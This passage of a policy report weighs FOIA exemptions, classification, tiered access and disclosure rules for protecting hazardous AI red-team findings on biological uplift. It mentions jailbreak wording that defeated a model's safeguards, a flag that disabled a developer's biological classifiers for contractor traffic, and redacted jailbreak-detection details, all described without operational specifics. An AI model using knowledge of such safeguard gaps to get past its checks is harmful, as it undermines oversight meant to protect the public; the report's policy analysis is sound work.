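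Marking a document as controlled unclassified information (CUI) affects how officials store and share it, but does not by itself exempt it from public release. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Rules in the eCFR require agencies to decide each request based on the document's content and the exemptions, whether or not the document is marked. The marking also creates no new punishment for leaks, and agencies can discipline staff for misusing CUI only as far as other rules allow.

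Some agencies tried to cite FOIA as their reason for marking information as CUI. A presentation from the National Archives (2018) rejects that reason, because FOIA is a law about disclosure and gives nobody the power to control information.

If the developer in the example finding gave its report to CAISI, CAISI could mark it as CUI, because the registry has a category for companies' proprietary information. If a journalist then requested the transcripts, CAISI would still need an exemption to refuse.

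### The two exemptions that matter most

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute protects from release. The statute must either leave the agency no discretion or define fairly precisely what it may withhold, and any statute passed since late October 2009 must also cite the exemption by its paragraph number. The agency then only has to show that the document is of the kind the statute describes. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule would probably qualify, but it covers only information that officials obtain under that Act.

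Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is "confidential" and comes from outside the government. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that for decades, courts treated information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store earned from food stamps.

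Under the new test, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court did not decide whether information given without such an assurance could also qualify. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, dissented in part, according to Willamette Law Online's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). He would also have required the agency to show that release would genuinely harm the owner's business.

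The ruling helps AI developers like the one in the example, which would no longer have to prove that publishing its transcripts would help a competitor. It would have to keep them private and get a promise of privacy from CAISI before sending them. The Trade Secrets Act also forbids federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority, and one who broke it by releasing the transcripts could go to prison for up to a year.

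But Exemption 4 protects a company's privacy and does not take danger to the public into account. If the developer no longer objected to publication, CAISI could not use the exemption to withhold the transcripts. The exemption also fits poorly when CAISI's own staff run the tests, because the agency then creates the results rather than obtaining them from a company. If CAISI did the work under a cooperative research and development agreement, another statute would let it withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, but a description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous could stay hazardous for much longer.

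Agencies once used FOIA's Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to withhold material that might help criminals or terrorists. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stores. FOIA now has no general exemption for unclassified information that is simply dangerous. One exemption covers records whose release could endanger someone's life, but only if an agency compiled them for law enforcement, which is not CAISI's job.

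### Four laws for four kinds of information

Congress has filled this gap for particular subjects. The four schemes below differ most in how they screen readers and punish leaks.

| Scheme | Who submits | Who may read | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent records | Laboratories and others that hold, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins | Federal officials; the secrecy clause sets no test for readers | None in the secrecy clause |
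| Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information (CVI) | Until 2023, owners of high-risk chemical plants | People with a need to know who have had training; officials may require a background check | Civil fines; discipline for federal staff |
| Safeguards information | Operators of nuclear plants and other holders of nuclear licences | People with a need to know who pass an FBI fingerprint check and a background check | Civil fines; prison for a wilful breach |
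| Protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) | Companies and others that volunteer it | Trained officials and contractors who need it to protect infrastructure | For federal employees, a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of their job |

The US select agent programme covers pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats to public health. Congress created it in 1996, a year after a man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria. Edwin's *Balancing Security and Transparency for BSAT Research* includes his order in the programme's history.

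The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* bars federal agencies from releasing certain information in response to FOIA requests: registration papers, the national database of who holds these agents and toxins, site security measures, and notices of theft, loss or accidental release. The ban still applies when one agency passes the information to another. It does not cover statistics about the programme, and agencies cannot use it to withhold anything from Congress. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)* lists 25 uses of the clause on security measures in records-request data for 2008 and 2009, 20 of them by the Department of Health and Human Services.

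A case at Texas A&M University showed the programme's weakness. In 2006 a laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a disease on the select agent list, and the university did not tell federal officials. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, discovered the infection in 2007 by requesting the university's files under Texas's public records law. The federal disclosure ban applies to federal agencies, so it did not cover a state university's copies. Federal officials halted the university's select agent research, and it paid a $1 million fine. This gap in the secrecy rules exposed the university's failure to report, which is a reason to leave outsiders some way to check.

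The law conceals which laboratory has a pathogen and how the building is guarded, but scientists may publish what they learn about the pathogen. An AI law modelled on it would hide which developer had a dangerous model, but any protection for the red-team transcripts would have to come from other rules.

From 2007, owners of high-risk chemical plants had to send the Department of Homeland Security assessments of their weaknesses and plans for fixing them. The U.S. Code (2023) exempted these documents from FOIA and barred their release under state and local records laws. In proceedings to enforce the law, courts had to treat them as if they were classified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) required anyone who received a document and should have known what it was to lock it away, mark it and report any leak.

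Even so, many people qualified to read the information. In 2022 alone, 14,252 people applied to become authorised users, according to the Federal Register's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024).

This was probably the most complete of the four secrecy rules, but its legal authority expired along with the duty to submit plans. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, still had the files, and hackers broke into the database six months after the lapse.

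CISA says it still protects the old files under a more general statute, which tells it to guard material from unauthorised disclosure. A requester could argue that this instruction is too vague for Exemption 3. According to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the programme was still discontinued in September 2026, and the number of CISA staff working on chemical security had dropped from 214 to 52 in a year. In August 2023 Axios had predicted that Congress would probably renew the programme the following month.

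**Nuclear plants.** Safeguards information covers details such as a nuclear plant's guard schedules and alarm layouts. Congress created the category in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. Like the chemical rule, it protects the company's own copies as well as the government's. It is the closest of the four to classification, but the plant's engineers need no security clearance.

Congress also limited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of the power. The Commission must apply the minimum restrictions necessary, justify them in regular reports that anyone can request, and accept review by the courts.

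The Commission's best-known failure of secrecy involved a label without those limits. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started an uncontrolled chain reaction. The Commission had agreed in 2004 to mark papers about the plant "Official Use Only", so the town's residents, who were most at risk, did not learn about the leak until 2007.

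**Infrastructure.** The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies volunteer, whereas the other three schemes protect information that companies must submit or keep. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the confidentiality is meant to encourage companies to volunteer it. If a company attaches a statement asking for protection, agencies may not release the information under FOIA. If the company also submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Congress and criminal investigators can still get it.

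Companies were slow to trust this offer. Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that many were unsure who would see their information and what the government would do with it. The Act also led to a dispute when Santa Clara County, California, submitted its digital map data to Homeland Security and then cited the Act to refuse a public request for the same data. In 2009 a state appeals court ruled against the county because the Act restricts those who receive protected information, not those who submit it.

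Voluntary biological reporting resembles this scheme more than it resembles the others, but its subject matter fits the Act poorly. The Act protects information about the security of critical infrastructure. The wording that got past the safeguards in the example might count as a weakness in a computer system that infrastructure relies on. The biologists' scores, which measure how much a model helps with a pathogen, are much harder to describe that way.

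### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the US government tried to share hazardous biology research with selected scientists without classifying it and without a statute to protect it. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

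The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and in December 2011 recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, for instance to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

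American officials looked for a way to share the full papers only with selected readers, but two sets of rules made this difficult. If a federal agency held the papers and decided who could read them, anyone could request them under FOIA, and no exemption clearly applied. Export rules generally exempt published research, but methods withheld from publication would lose that exemption, so sending them to a foreign scientist might require a licence. The Dutch government separately told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*.

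Classification was an unattractive alternative. A 1985 presidential directive makes it the government's means of restricting federally funded basic research when national security requires it. But Fouchier worked abroad, and the people who most needed the details included health officials without American clearance in countries where H5N1 was circulating.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, journal editors and officials in Geneva. They concluded that nobody could set up a system of limited access quickly enough, given the complexity of national and international laws, and favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the main parts of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

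The board also changed its mind because the revised papers were clearer about how dangerous the viruses were, and because it heard new evidence that the findings would help surveillance. Still, by March the choice was effectively between publishing everything and publishing an incomplete paper with no way to get the rest.

### Tiered access at IBBIS

Thirteen years later, on October 2, 2025, *Science* published a paper with some of its data held back, and this time a system existed for sharing the withheld data. Researchers led by Microsoft had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some got past the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. They worked in confidence with manufacturers and biosecurity organisations for ten months and delayed publication until improved screening was widely in use, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

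The authors and the journal asked the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, to decide who has a legitimate need for the rest, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports. The system works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their employer and what they want the material for.
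2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. The researcher signs an agreement, which includes a duty of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS provides material from the appropriate tier. The tiers run from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the most hazardous software.

The agreement with IBBIS also provides for releasing material once the risk has subsided and for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system permanently.

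The IBBIS system avoids the FOIA problem because no US agency holds the data. FOIA could still apply if a federal scientist obtained a copy for official work, since that copy would probably become an agency record. Contracts are also a weaker deterrent than criminal law. If someone broke an agreement, IBBIS could sue them or refuse them further access, but it could not prosecute them.

IBBIS is also not fully independent of the research it safeguards. According to a Microsoft podcast page, its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper. This matters little here, since the researchers wanted others to check their study. Outsiders would have more reason to worry if an AI developer chose and paid the custodian of its own unfavourable test results.

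### What an AI biology scheme could copy

CAISI and developers could adopt several of these features by agreement. CAISI could give a written assurance of privacy before each submission, which would strengthen its case under Exemption 4. The IBBIS tiers correspond closely to the layers of a red-team result, so an agreement could let many officials read the conclusion, fewer read the method, and a few named biologists read the transcripts. The agreement could also set a date for reviewing whether the material is still hazardous.

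Agreements can also reduce the need for an exemption. FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If CAISI's biologists read the transcripts on the developer's computers and took no copies, a journalist would probably have nothing to request. But CAISI could not go back to the transcripts later if the developer deleted them or the two sides disagreed about what they had contained.

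Other features need an act of Congress. Only a statute could require agencies to withhold all hazardous biological results, including those from CAISI's own testers and those a company is willing to make public. It would have to cite Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. Only Congress could block release under every state's records laws, as it did in the chemical law, or make it a crime for contractors and outside experts to leak transcripts that no other criminal law protects. Congress could also clarify when officials may share findings with foreign governments and scientists without an export licence.

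The hardest drafting question is whether such a law should bind the developer's own copies, as the nuclear and chemical rules do. The company has the wording that defeated the safeguards whether or not it sends a report, so a rule limited to government copies would let the company decide how to handle the originals. But a rule that covered privately produced knowledge about biology would restrict what scientists may say, and courts would probably examine it closely under the First Amendment. A transcript about a virus may also contain facts that vaccine researchers need, unlike a nuclear plant's alarm layout, which is easy to define and has no scientific use.

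A new statute could also include the older statutes' checks, such as access for Congress, public statistics and the duty to use the minimum restrictions necessary. To avoid the chemical programme's problem, Congress could put an expiry date on the duty to report but not on the secrecy of information companies had already reported.

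## Does confidential reporting protect hazardous findings as well as classification does?

Classification protects the government's copy of a hazardous finding better than confidential reporting does. Neither usually protects the developer's original copy, which stays on the company's computers.

### Whom each regime binds

A confidentiality rule applies to the people who receive a report. If the developer in the example finding sent its transcripts to the AI Office, Article 78 of the EU AI Act would require officials there to keep them secret. If it sent them to the US Commerce Department in answer to a compulsory survey, the Defense Production Act would do the same. Neither rule restricts the developer, which could still email the transcripts to a contractor or post them online, though doing so would normally be against its interests. US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to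 make a biological weapon, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient does, so it would not cover careless publication.

Classification binds everyone who holds the information lawfully. Under Executive Order 13526, people may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement and they need the information for government work. The order's sanctions cover officials, contractors and grantees, and apply to negligent as well as deliberate disclosure.

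But the order's ownership condition leaves out most private work. A rule in the eCFR for companies with security clearances is stricter. If such a company creates information outside a classified contract and believes it may need classification, the company must protect it as though it were classified and send it to the interested agency. The agency can classify the information only if it also incorporates classified information that the company had already received. Findings by biologists who test a commercial model using their own training and the open literature would not meet that condition. The rule makes an exception for nuclear data, which the Department of Energy may classify even when a company generated them privately.

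An agency that cannot classify a company's work can still ask the company to protect it. NASA has a rule for proposals that it declines to fund but would consider classifying if the government had jurisdiction over them. NASA explains why the proposal needs safeguarding, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive, and instructs the company to treat the proposal as classified until another agency gives an advisory opinion. CAISI could make a similar request about a transcript, but a developer with no federal contracts would have little to lose by refusing.

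The government could also pay for the most dangerous tests. Results that a developer produced for an agency under a classified contract would meet the ownership condition, and everyone who worked on them would need a clearance. Results of tests the developer had already run for itself would remain outside the classification system.

### The two regimes compared

| | Confidential reporting | Classification |
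|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the secret | Officials who receive the report | Everyone with authorised access, including contractors |
| Vetting of readers | Often none beyond ordinary hiring; California requires a need to know | Eligibility check, signed agreement, training and a need to know |
| Storage and networks | Ordinary agency systems, with basic controls for CUI | Approved safes or vaults, alarms, and separate networks |
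| Main US penalties for a leak | Up to a year in prison and loss of the job, for federal employees | Up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act |
| Public-records requests | The agency needs an exemption that fits | Exemption 1 covers properly classified records |
| Court discovery | A judge can limit who reads the documents | The government can try to withhold them entirely |
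| Duration | Depends on the law, the agreement or the company's wishes | Ten years by default, up to 25, and longer for some weapons information |

### Penalties for leaking

No single law makes every leak of classified information a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Prosecutors choose among overlapping statutes, the best known of which is the Espionage Act of 1917. It punishes people who wilfully pass information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to it. The Act is older than the modern classification system, but courts have generally required proof that the government kept the information closely, which a classification marking helps to show. A red-team transcript that only a company had ever held would probably fall outside the Act.

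The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* applies to officials, contractors and consultants who knowingly remove classified documents to keep them somewhere unauthorised. An official could break this law by taking a classified transcript home, even without showing the transcript to anyone.

Congress has also passed laws to protect particular kinds of secrets, and some of these laws require almost no proof of bad intent (Papandrea, 2015, *National security information disclosures and the role of intent*). One covers classified information about communications intelligence, but no equivalent law covers biological weapons.

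The main criminal penalty for leaking an unclassified report comes from the Trade Secrets Act, unless officials obtained the report through a Defense Production Act survey. The Trade Secrets Act covers information about a company's trade secrets, processes and operations, which would include the test methods in the example finding. The transcripts probably qualify too, because they show how the company's product works. The Act applies to federal employees and a few others, such as private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. If a virologist working for CAISI as a contractor leaked the transcripts, CAISI could probably do little more than sue or end the contract, whereas the virologist would risk prison if CAISI had lawfully classified its copy.

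### Records requests, lawsuits and time

Classification has an advantage when a journalist requests a document under FOIA. *Exemption 1*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reproduces the clause that lets agencies withhold information kept secret under an executive order for national defence or foreign policy, provided that it is "in fact properly classified". Exemption 1 is based on danger to the country, whereas Exemption 4 protects a company's privacy. CAISI could use Exemption 1 to withhold hazardous transcripts from its own tests. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may also refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is classified.

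In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Judges usually protect commercial secrets by limiting who may read them, but the developer still has to hand them over. If a victim's family sued the developer after a biological attack, the family's lawyers and expert witnesses might therefore read the red-team transcripts. Requiring officials to keep the results secret would not prevent this, because the family would request the transcripts from the developer.

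The government has a stronger defence for military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege to withhold them from a lawsuit entirely, which the government can claim even when both parties are private. The material does not formally have to be classified, but a judge would probably be more sceptical of the claim if officials had kept it as an ordinary business record.

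Classification can also last too long. The wording that got past the safeguards in the example finding might be harmless within months, once developers had fixed their models. Officials can set an earlier date or event for declassification, such as the completion of those fixes, but the default is ten years. Agencies may keep information secret for more than 25 years if it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Old secrets also accumulate. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes a backlog of more than 400 million pages that were at least 25 years old. Protection under Exemption 4, by contrast, can end too soon, while the biology is still dangerous.

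### The 2024 break-in at the chemical security database

In January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system through which chemical plants had sent their security documents to the government. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti device in the system. The intruder used it several times over two days before CISA noticed suspicious activity on January 26 and disconnected the system. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that the attack relied on a vulnerability in Ivanti's products and that CISA took two systems offline in response.

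The intruder may have had access to:

- surveys listing the chemicals at each plant, their amounts and their containers;
- assessments of each plant's weaknesses, including where its security features were;
- security plans describing fences, locks, alarms and computer defences;
- personal details of people whom the government had checked for terrorist links;
- user accounts, including those of people authorised to read the protected documents, according to a letter from CISA (2024).

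CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not include the keys. These findings are reassuring, although they come from the agency's investigation of its own system.

The programme's training requirement, need-to-know rule and fines could not stop an outsider who attacked through a faulty device. Encryption probably did more to protect the files. Although the programme had lapsed, the system still held years of sensitive files in one place. A government that received transcripts from every frontier developer would create a similar target. Officials could make it smaller by reading the transcripts on the developers' computers, or by deleting their copies after use.

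The warnings were slow. Press reports of the intrusion began in March, but CISA did not officially disclose it until June, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. CISA also had no contact details for the people it had checked for terrorist links, so it asked the plants to notify them. An AI developer would have even more reason than a chemical plant to want a deadline for such warnings written into its reporting agreement, because a plant can change its locks after a late warning but nobody can change the biology in a stolen transcript.

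Classification would probably have stopped this intruder, because agencies keep classified files on networks separate from the public internet. It would also have excluded many of the people the programme relied on, since clearing thousands of readers would have been slow and expensive.

### The Discord leak

Classified networks are harder to attack from outside, but they can give many insiders access to the same files. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit and received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. He used a secure workstation to run hundreds of searches unrelated to his job, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. In 2022 and 2023 he posted hundreds of pages of classified material on Discord, an online chat platform. The material included descriptions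 of the war in Ukraine and of troop movements.

The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) explains how he was able to do this for so long. At first he typed out passages from the documents, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them. Nobody monitored what staff printed, and members of the three-person night crew sometimes worked alone for hours. Many colleagues believed that a clearance and network access entitled them to read anything on the network, although the rules also required a need to know.

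People in Jack Teixeira's unit had noticed as many as four suspicious incidents. In one, a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did. Three people who understood their duty to report deliberately withheld the full details from the proper security officials. Some feared the officials might "overreact". The investigators concluded a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

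Teixeira had been trained to protect secrets and his superiors had warned him twice, yet the threat of prison did not deter him. His 15-year sentence was fifteen times the maximum prison term under the Trade Secrets Act. His case is a reason to doubt that harsher penalties alone would keep biological transcripts safe. If officials put the transcripts in a large, searchable classified library, a computer technician with no knowledge of biology might be able to print them.

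Officials can further restrict classified information to a small group by creating a special access programme. Unless the President authorises someone else, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their principal deputies can create one. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would need the President's authorisation or another department's help.

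These two cases cannot show which system leaks more often, because outsiders learn only of leaks that become public and the classified system holds far more material.

### What each layer of the example finding needs

Classifying the example finding's conclusion, that the model reached the developer's biological threshold, would add almost no protection. The developer would probably publish the conclusion within weeks, and California and the EU require public summaries from large developers. Secrecy might be justified for a few days while the gap in the safeguards remained open, and a confidential report could provide that.

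Confidential reporting is also a reasonable fit for the red-teaming method. The Trade Secrets Act covers the tasks, scoring and techniques because they are company processes. A leak could do some harm, but classification would exclude many of the outside scientists who need these details to check the conclusion, because they have no clearance.

The hazardous content includes two kinds of material that require different handling. The wording that got past the safeguards becomes less useful to attackers as developers fix their models, and classifying it could delay the engineers who need it quickly to make those fixes. The transcripts of useful biological answers may stay dangerous for decades, and very few people need to read them in full, so they are the strongest candidates for classification.

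Officials could protect the transcripts without classifying the whole report. Executive Order 13526 recommends putting classified passages in a separate addendum when they are a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The government's copy could then be an unclassified report on the conclusion and the method, with the transcripts in a classified addendum.

### The case for classifying the hazardous content

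The strongest argument for classification is that a leak would be irreversible and the harm could be extreme. If a model has given a workable answer to a hard problem in making a weapon, a year in prison seems a weak deterrent to an official who might leak it, and an ordinary agency network seems a poor place to keep it. Classification restricts the material to vetted readers and separate networks, and provides a FOIA exemption based on danger. It would also cover hazardous results from CAISI's own tests, which don't fit well under the rules for company secrets.

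The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that would damage national security. A transcript in which a model put scattered findings into a working sequence might qualify, even if every finding came from published papers, provided the government owned or controlled the transcript.

A better objection is that anyone at the company who can use the version without safeguards can reproduce the transcript by asking the same questions again. Officials would be securing one copy of an answer while the model that produced it ran on commercial servers. This weakens the case for classification but does not defeat it, because a transcript that experts have checked is more useful to an attacker than a model whose answers the attacker cannot judge, and it is much easier to smuggle out than the model's weights.

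Supporters of confidential reporting can also point out that an agreement could provide many of the same controls as classification. CAISI could limit the transcripts to a few named biologists, keep them on a computer with no internet connection and log every reading. With so few readers, the transcripts might be better protected than the documents Teixeira read on a classified network. But an agreement could not create a new crime or a new FOIA exemption.

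### The case against

The main argument against classification is that it reduces the number of people who can fix the problem. OpenAI corrected the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing the model. If CAISI had found the fault and classified its report, engineers without clearances could not have read the details. Many AI researchers are not US citizens, and the government rarely gives clearances to non-citizens.

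In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A fault in a model that the public already uses might justify this, but a fault in an unreleased model probably would not. Officials could instead write an unclassified warning that described the fault and left out the biology. That would often be enough for engineers to repair a safeguard, although they sometimes need the exact exchange with the model to reproduce a failure.

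Classification can also hinder defenders after a leak. Information stays classified even when someone publishes it without permission. A rule in the eCFR requires cleared companies to keep protecting it after it has appeared in the media, and to notify the government if an employee downloads it. If a classified bypass appeared on a public forum, cleared engineers would have to follow these rules while attackers copied it freely.

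The other serious objection is about free speech. Leak prosecutions can raise First Amendment concerns, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and trying to stop a company or scientist from publishing their own work would raise harder ones. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had compiled from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

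A general law against publishing privately produced biological results would raise that question again, and biology has far more peaceful uses than the hydrogen bomb. Vaccine researchers might have to ask officials which of their findings they could discuss. Confidential reporting avoids most of this objection because it restricts only officials, but for the same reason it cannot stop a reckless developer from publishing.

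Supporters of classification can partly answer the constitutional objection by proposing to classify only the transcripts that CAISI's testers produce, or that a developer produces under a classified contract. Officials and contractors accept limits on what they may say when they sign a non-disclosure agreement, and courts have generally enforced such agreements, so this would raise much less constitutional difficulty than a rule for everyone. But only the companies' own security would protect the transcripts that developers produce for themselves.

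## What is published, and what goes only to officials?

A developer can report a dangerous finding by publishing a redacted version and giving officials the full text, with the hazardous passages in a confidential annex. Customers, scientists and rival developers can learn about the finding from the public version, and officials can check the evidence behind it in the annex.

In the European Union, signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report with almost nothing removed, and publish a summary of it. California has only public reporting. A developer there may cut passages from what it publishes, but they stay in the company's files and no official routinely receives them.

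### What developers may remove

SB 53 lets a developer put its public summaries in a system card, so a company that already issues these cards needs no separate report. The developer may redact the summaries only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

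In the example finding, the developer could write that it had removed two pages about a way around the safeguards because publishing them might help people misuse this model or others. Readers would then know that the safeguards had a gap and roughly why the developer withheld the details.

But developers have to explain only redactions, and SB 53 requires only summaries. A developer that left the biologists' scores out of its summary would have redacted nothing, so it would not have to explain the omission. The main limit on such omissions is a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

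Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

| | California (SB 53) | EU Code (Measure 10.2) |
|---|---|---|
| When to publish | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
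| Minimum content on risk | Large developers: summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | High-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards |
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | Required, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Not required |
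| Who holds the full text | The developer, for five years | The AI Office and the developer |

Under the Code, the developer first judges whether publication is necessary. It could argue that a public summary would not reduce risk because the AI Office already has the full report. That argument would be weak for the example finding, because rival developers do not see the Model Report and their models might have the same gap.

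Public safety is not one of the Code's two grounds for removal, and a transcript of useful biological answers does not fit neatly under either. This probably makes little difference, since a summary made of high-level descriptions would not include transcripts.

### System cards and Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model. It also publishes Risk Reports, which assess its safeguards and cover all its models, including any it uses only internally. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

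Anthropic published the first Risk Report under this policy in February 2026. It included an uplift trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the internet but not Claude scored 25%. Those with a version of Claude Opus 4 that had its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, although all of them made critical errors. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. The result was below that threshold, but the difference was within the trial's margin of error of 13 percentage points, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards.

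The report is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model, but Anthropic did not repeat the trial for it. These figures therefore do not show how much Anthropic's best model at the time would have helped the same people. The company reserves these expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where it has to decide whether weaker safeguards are enough.

Anthropic published a clear pass mark for some tests but not for others. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to plan difficult virology work, and their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, above the 1.8 needed to rule out the higher level of danger. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, the model scored 0.603 against 0.14 for people with PhDs, but Anthropic said it was unclear how this test related to any threshold. thezvi's complaint that readers never learn which number would count as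 dangerous is fair for some of the tests.

In the biological sections, Anthropic mostly redacted information about safeguards. It removed parts of its account of:

- how it vets customers who may use its models without the biological classifiers;
- how it searches for leaked access keys and for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards;
- how far jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

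It also removed a whole section, as well as the description of one of the eight ways it thought an attacker might get sustained help from a model. Only that description's heading, "Threat variant 7", remains.

OpenAI's system cards also include biological scores, some from outside testers. SecureBio published its own summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

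### The contractors who had no classifiers

Anthropic's next general Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, disclosed that the company had failed to run its biological classifiers on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

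Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with only basic technical training. One of them would probably have hired such a person. The cause was a software flag intended for internal use, which turned off both the classifiers and the logging that would have alerted reviewers to the traffic.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. This is some reassurance that nobody used the gap to plan an attack, but Anthropic ran the search itself, using its own model.

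The February report's list of who could use the models without classifiers covered up to 10,000 exemptions at a life sciences company, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people. It omitted the 50,000 contractors. Anthropic had probably not yet discovered the gap. If so, officials who read an unredacted copy would have seen the same incomplete list, because a confidential annex can contain only what the developer knows.

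In February, Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk of known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic changed that earlier rating to "low" in August, and thinks the company was right to worry most that there might be other mistakes of this kind.

The disclosure gave the dates, the numbers and the cause, and it helped attackers very little because Anthropic had closed the gap four months earlier. A developer can evidently publish a lot about a failed safeguard after fixing it. The information would have been more useful to officials in April, but California's incident rules would not have required Anthropic to tell Cal OES unless somebody had been harmed.

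### Dividing up the example finding

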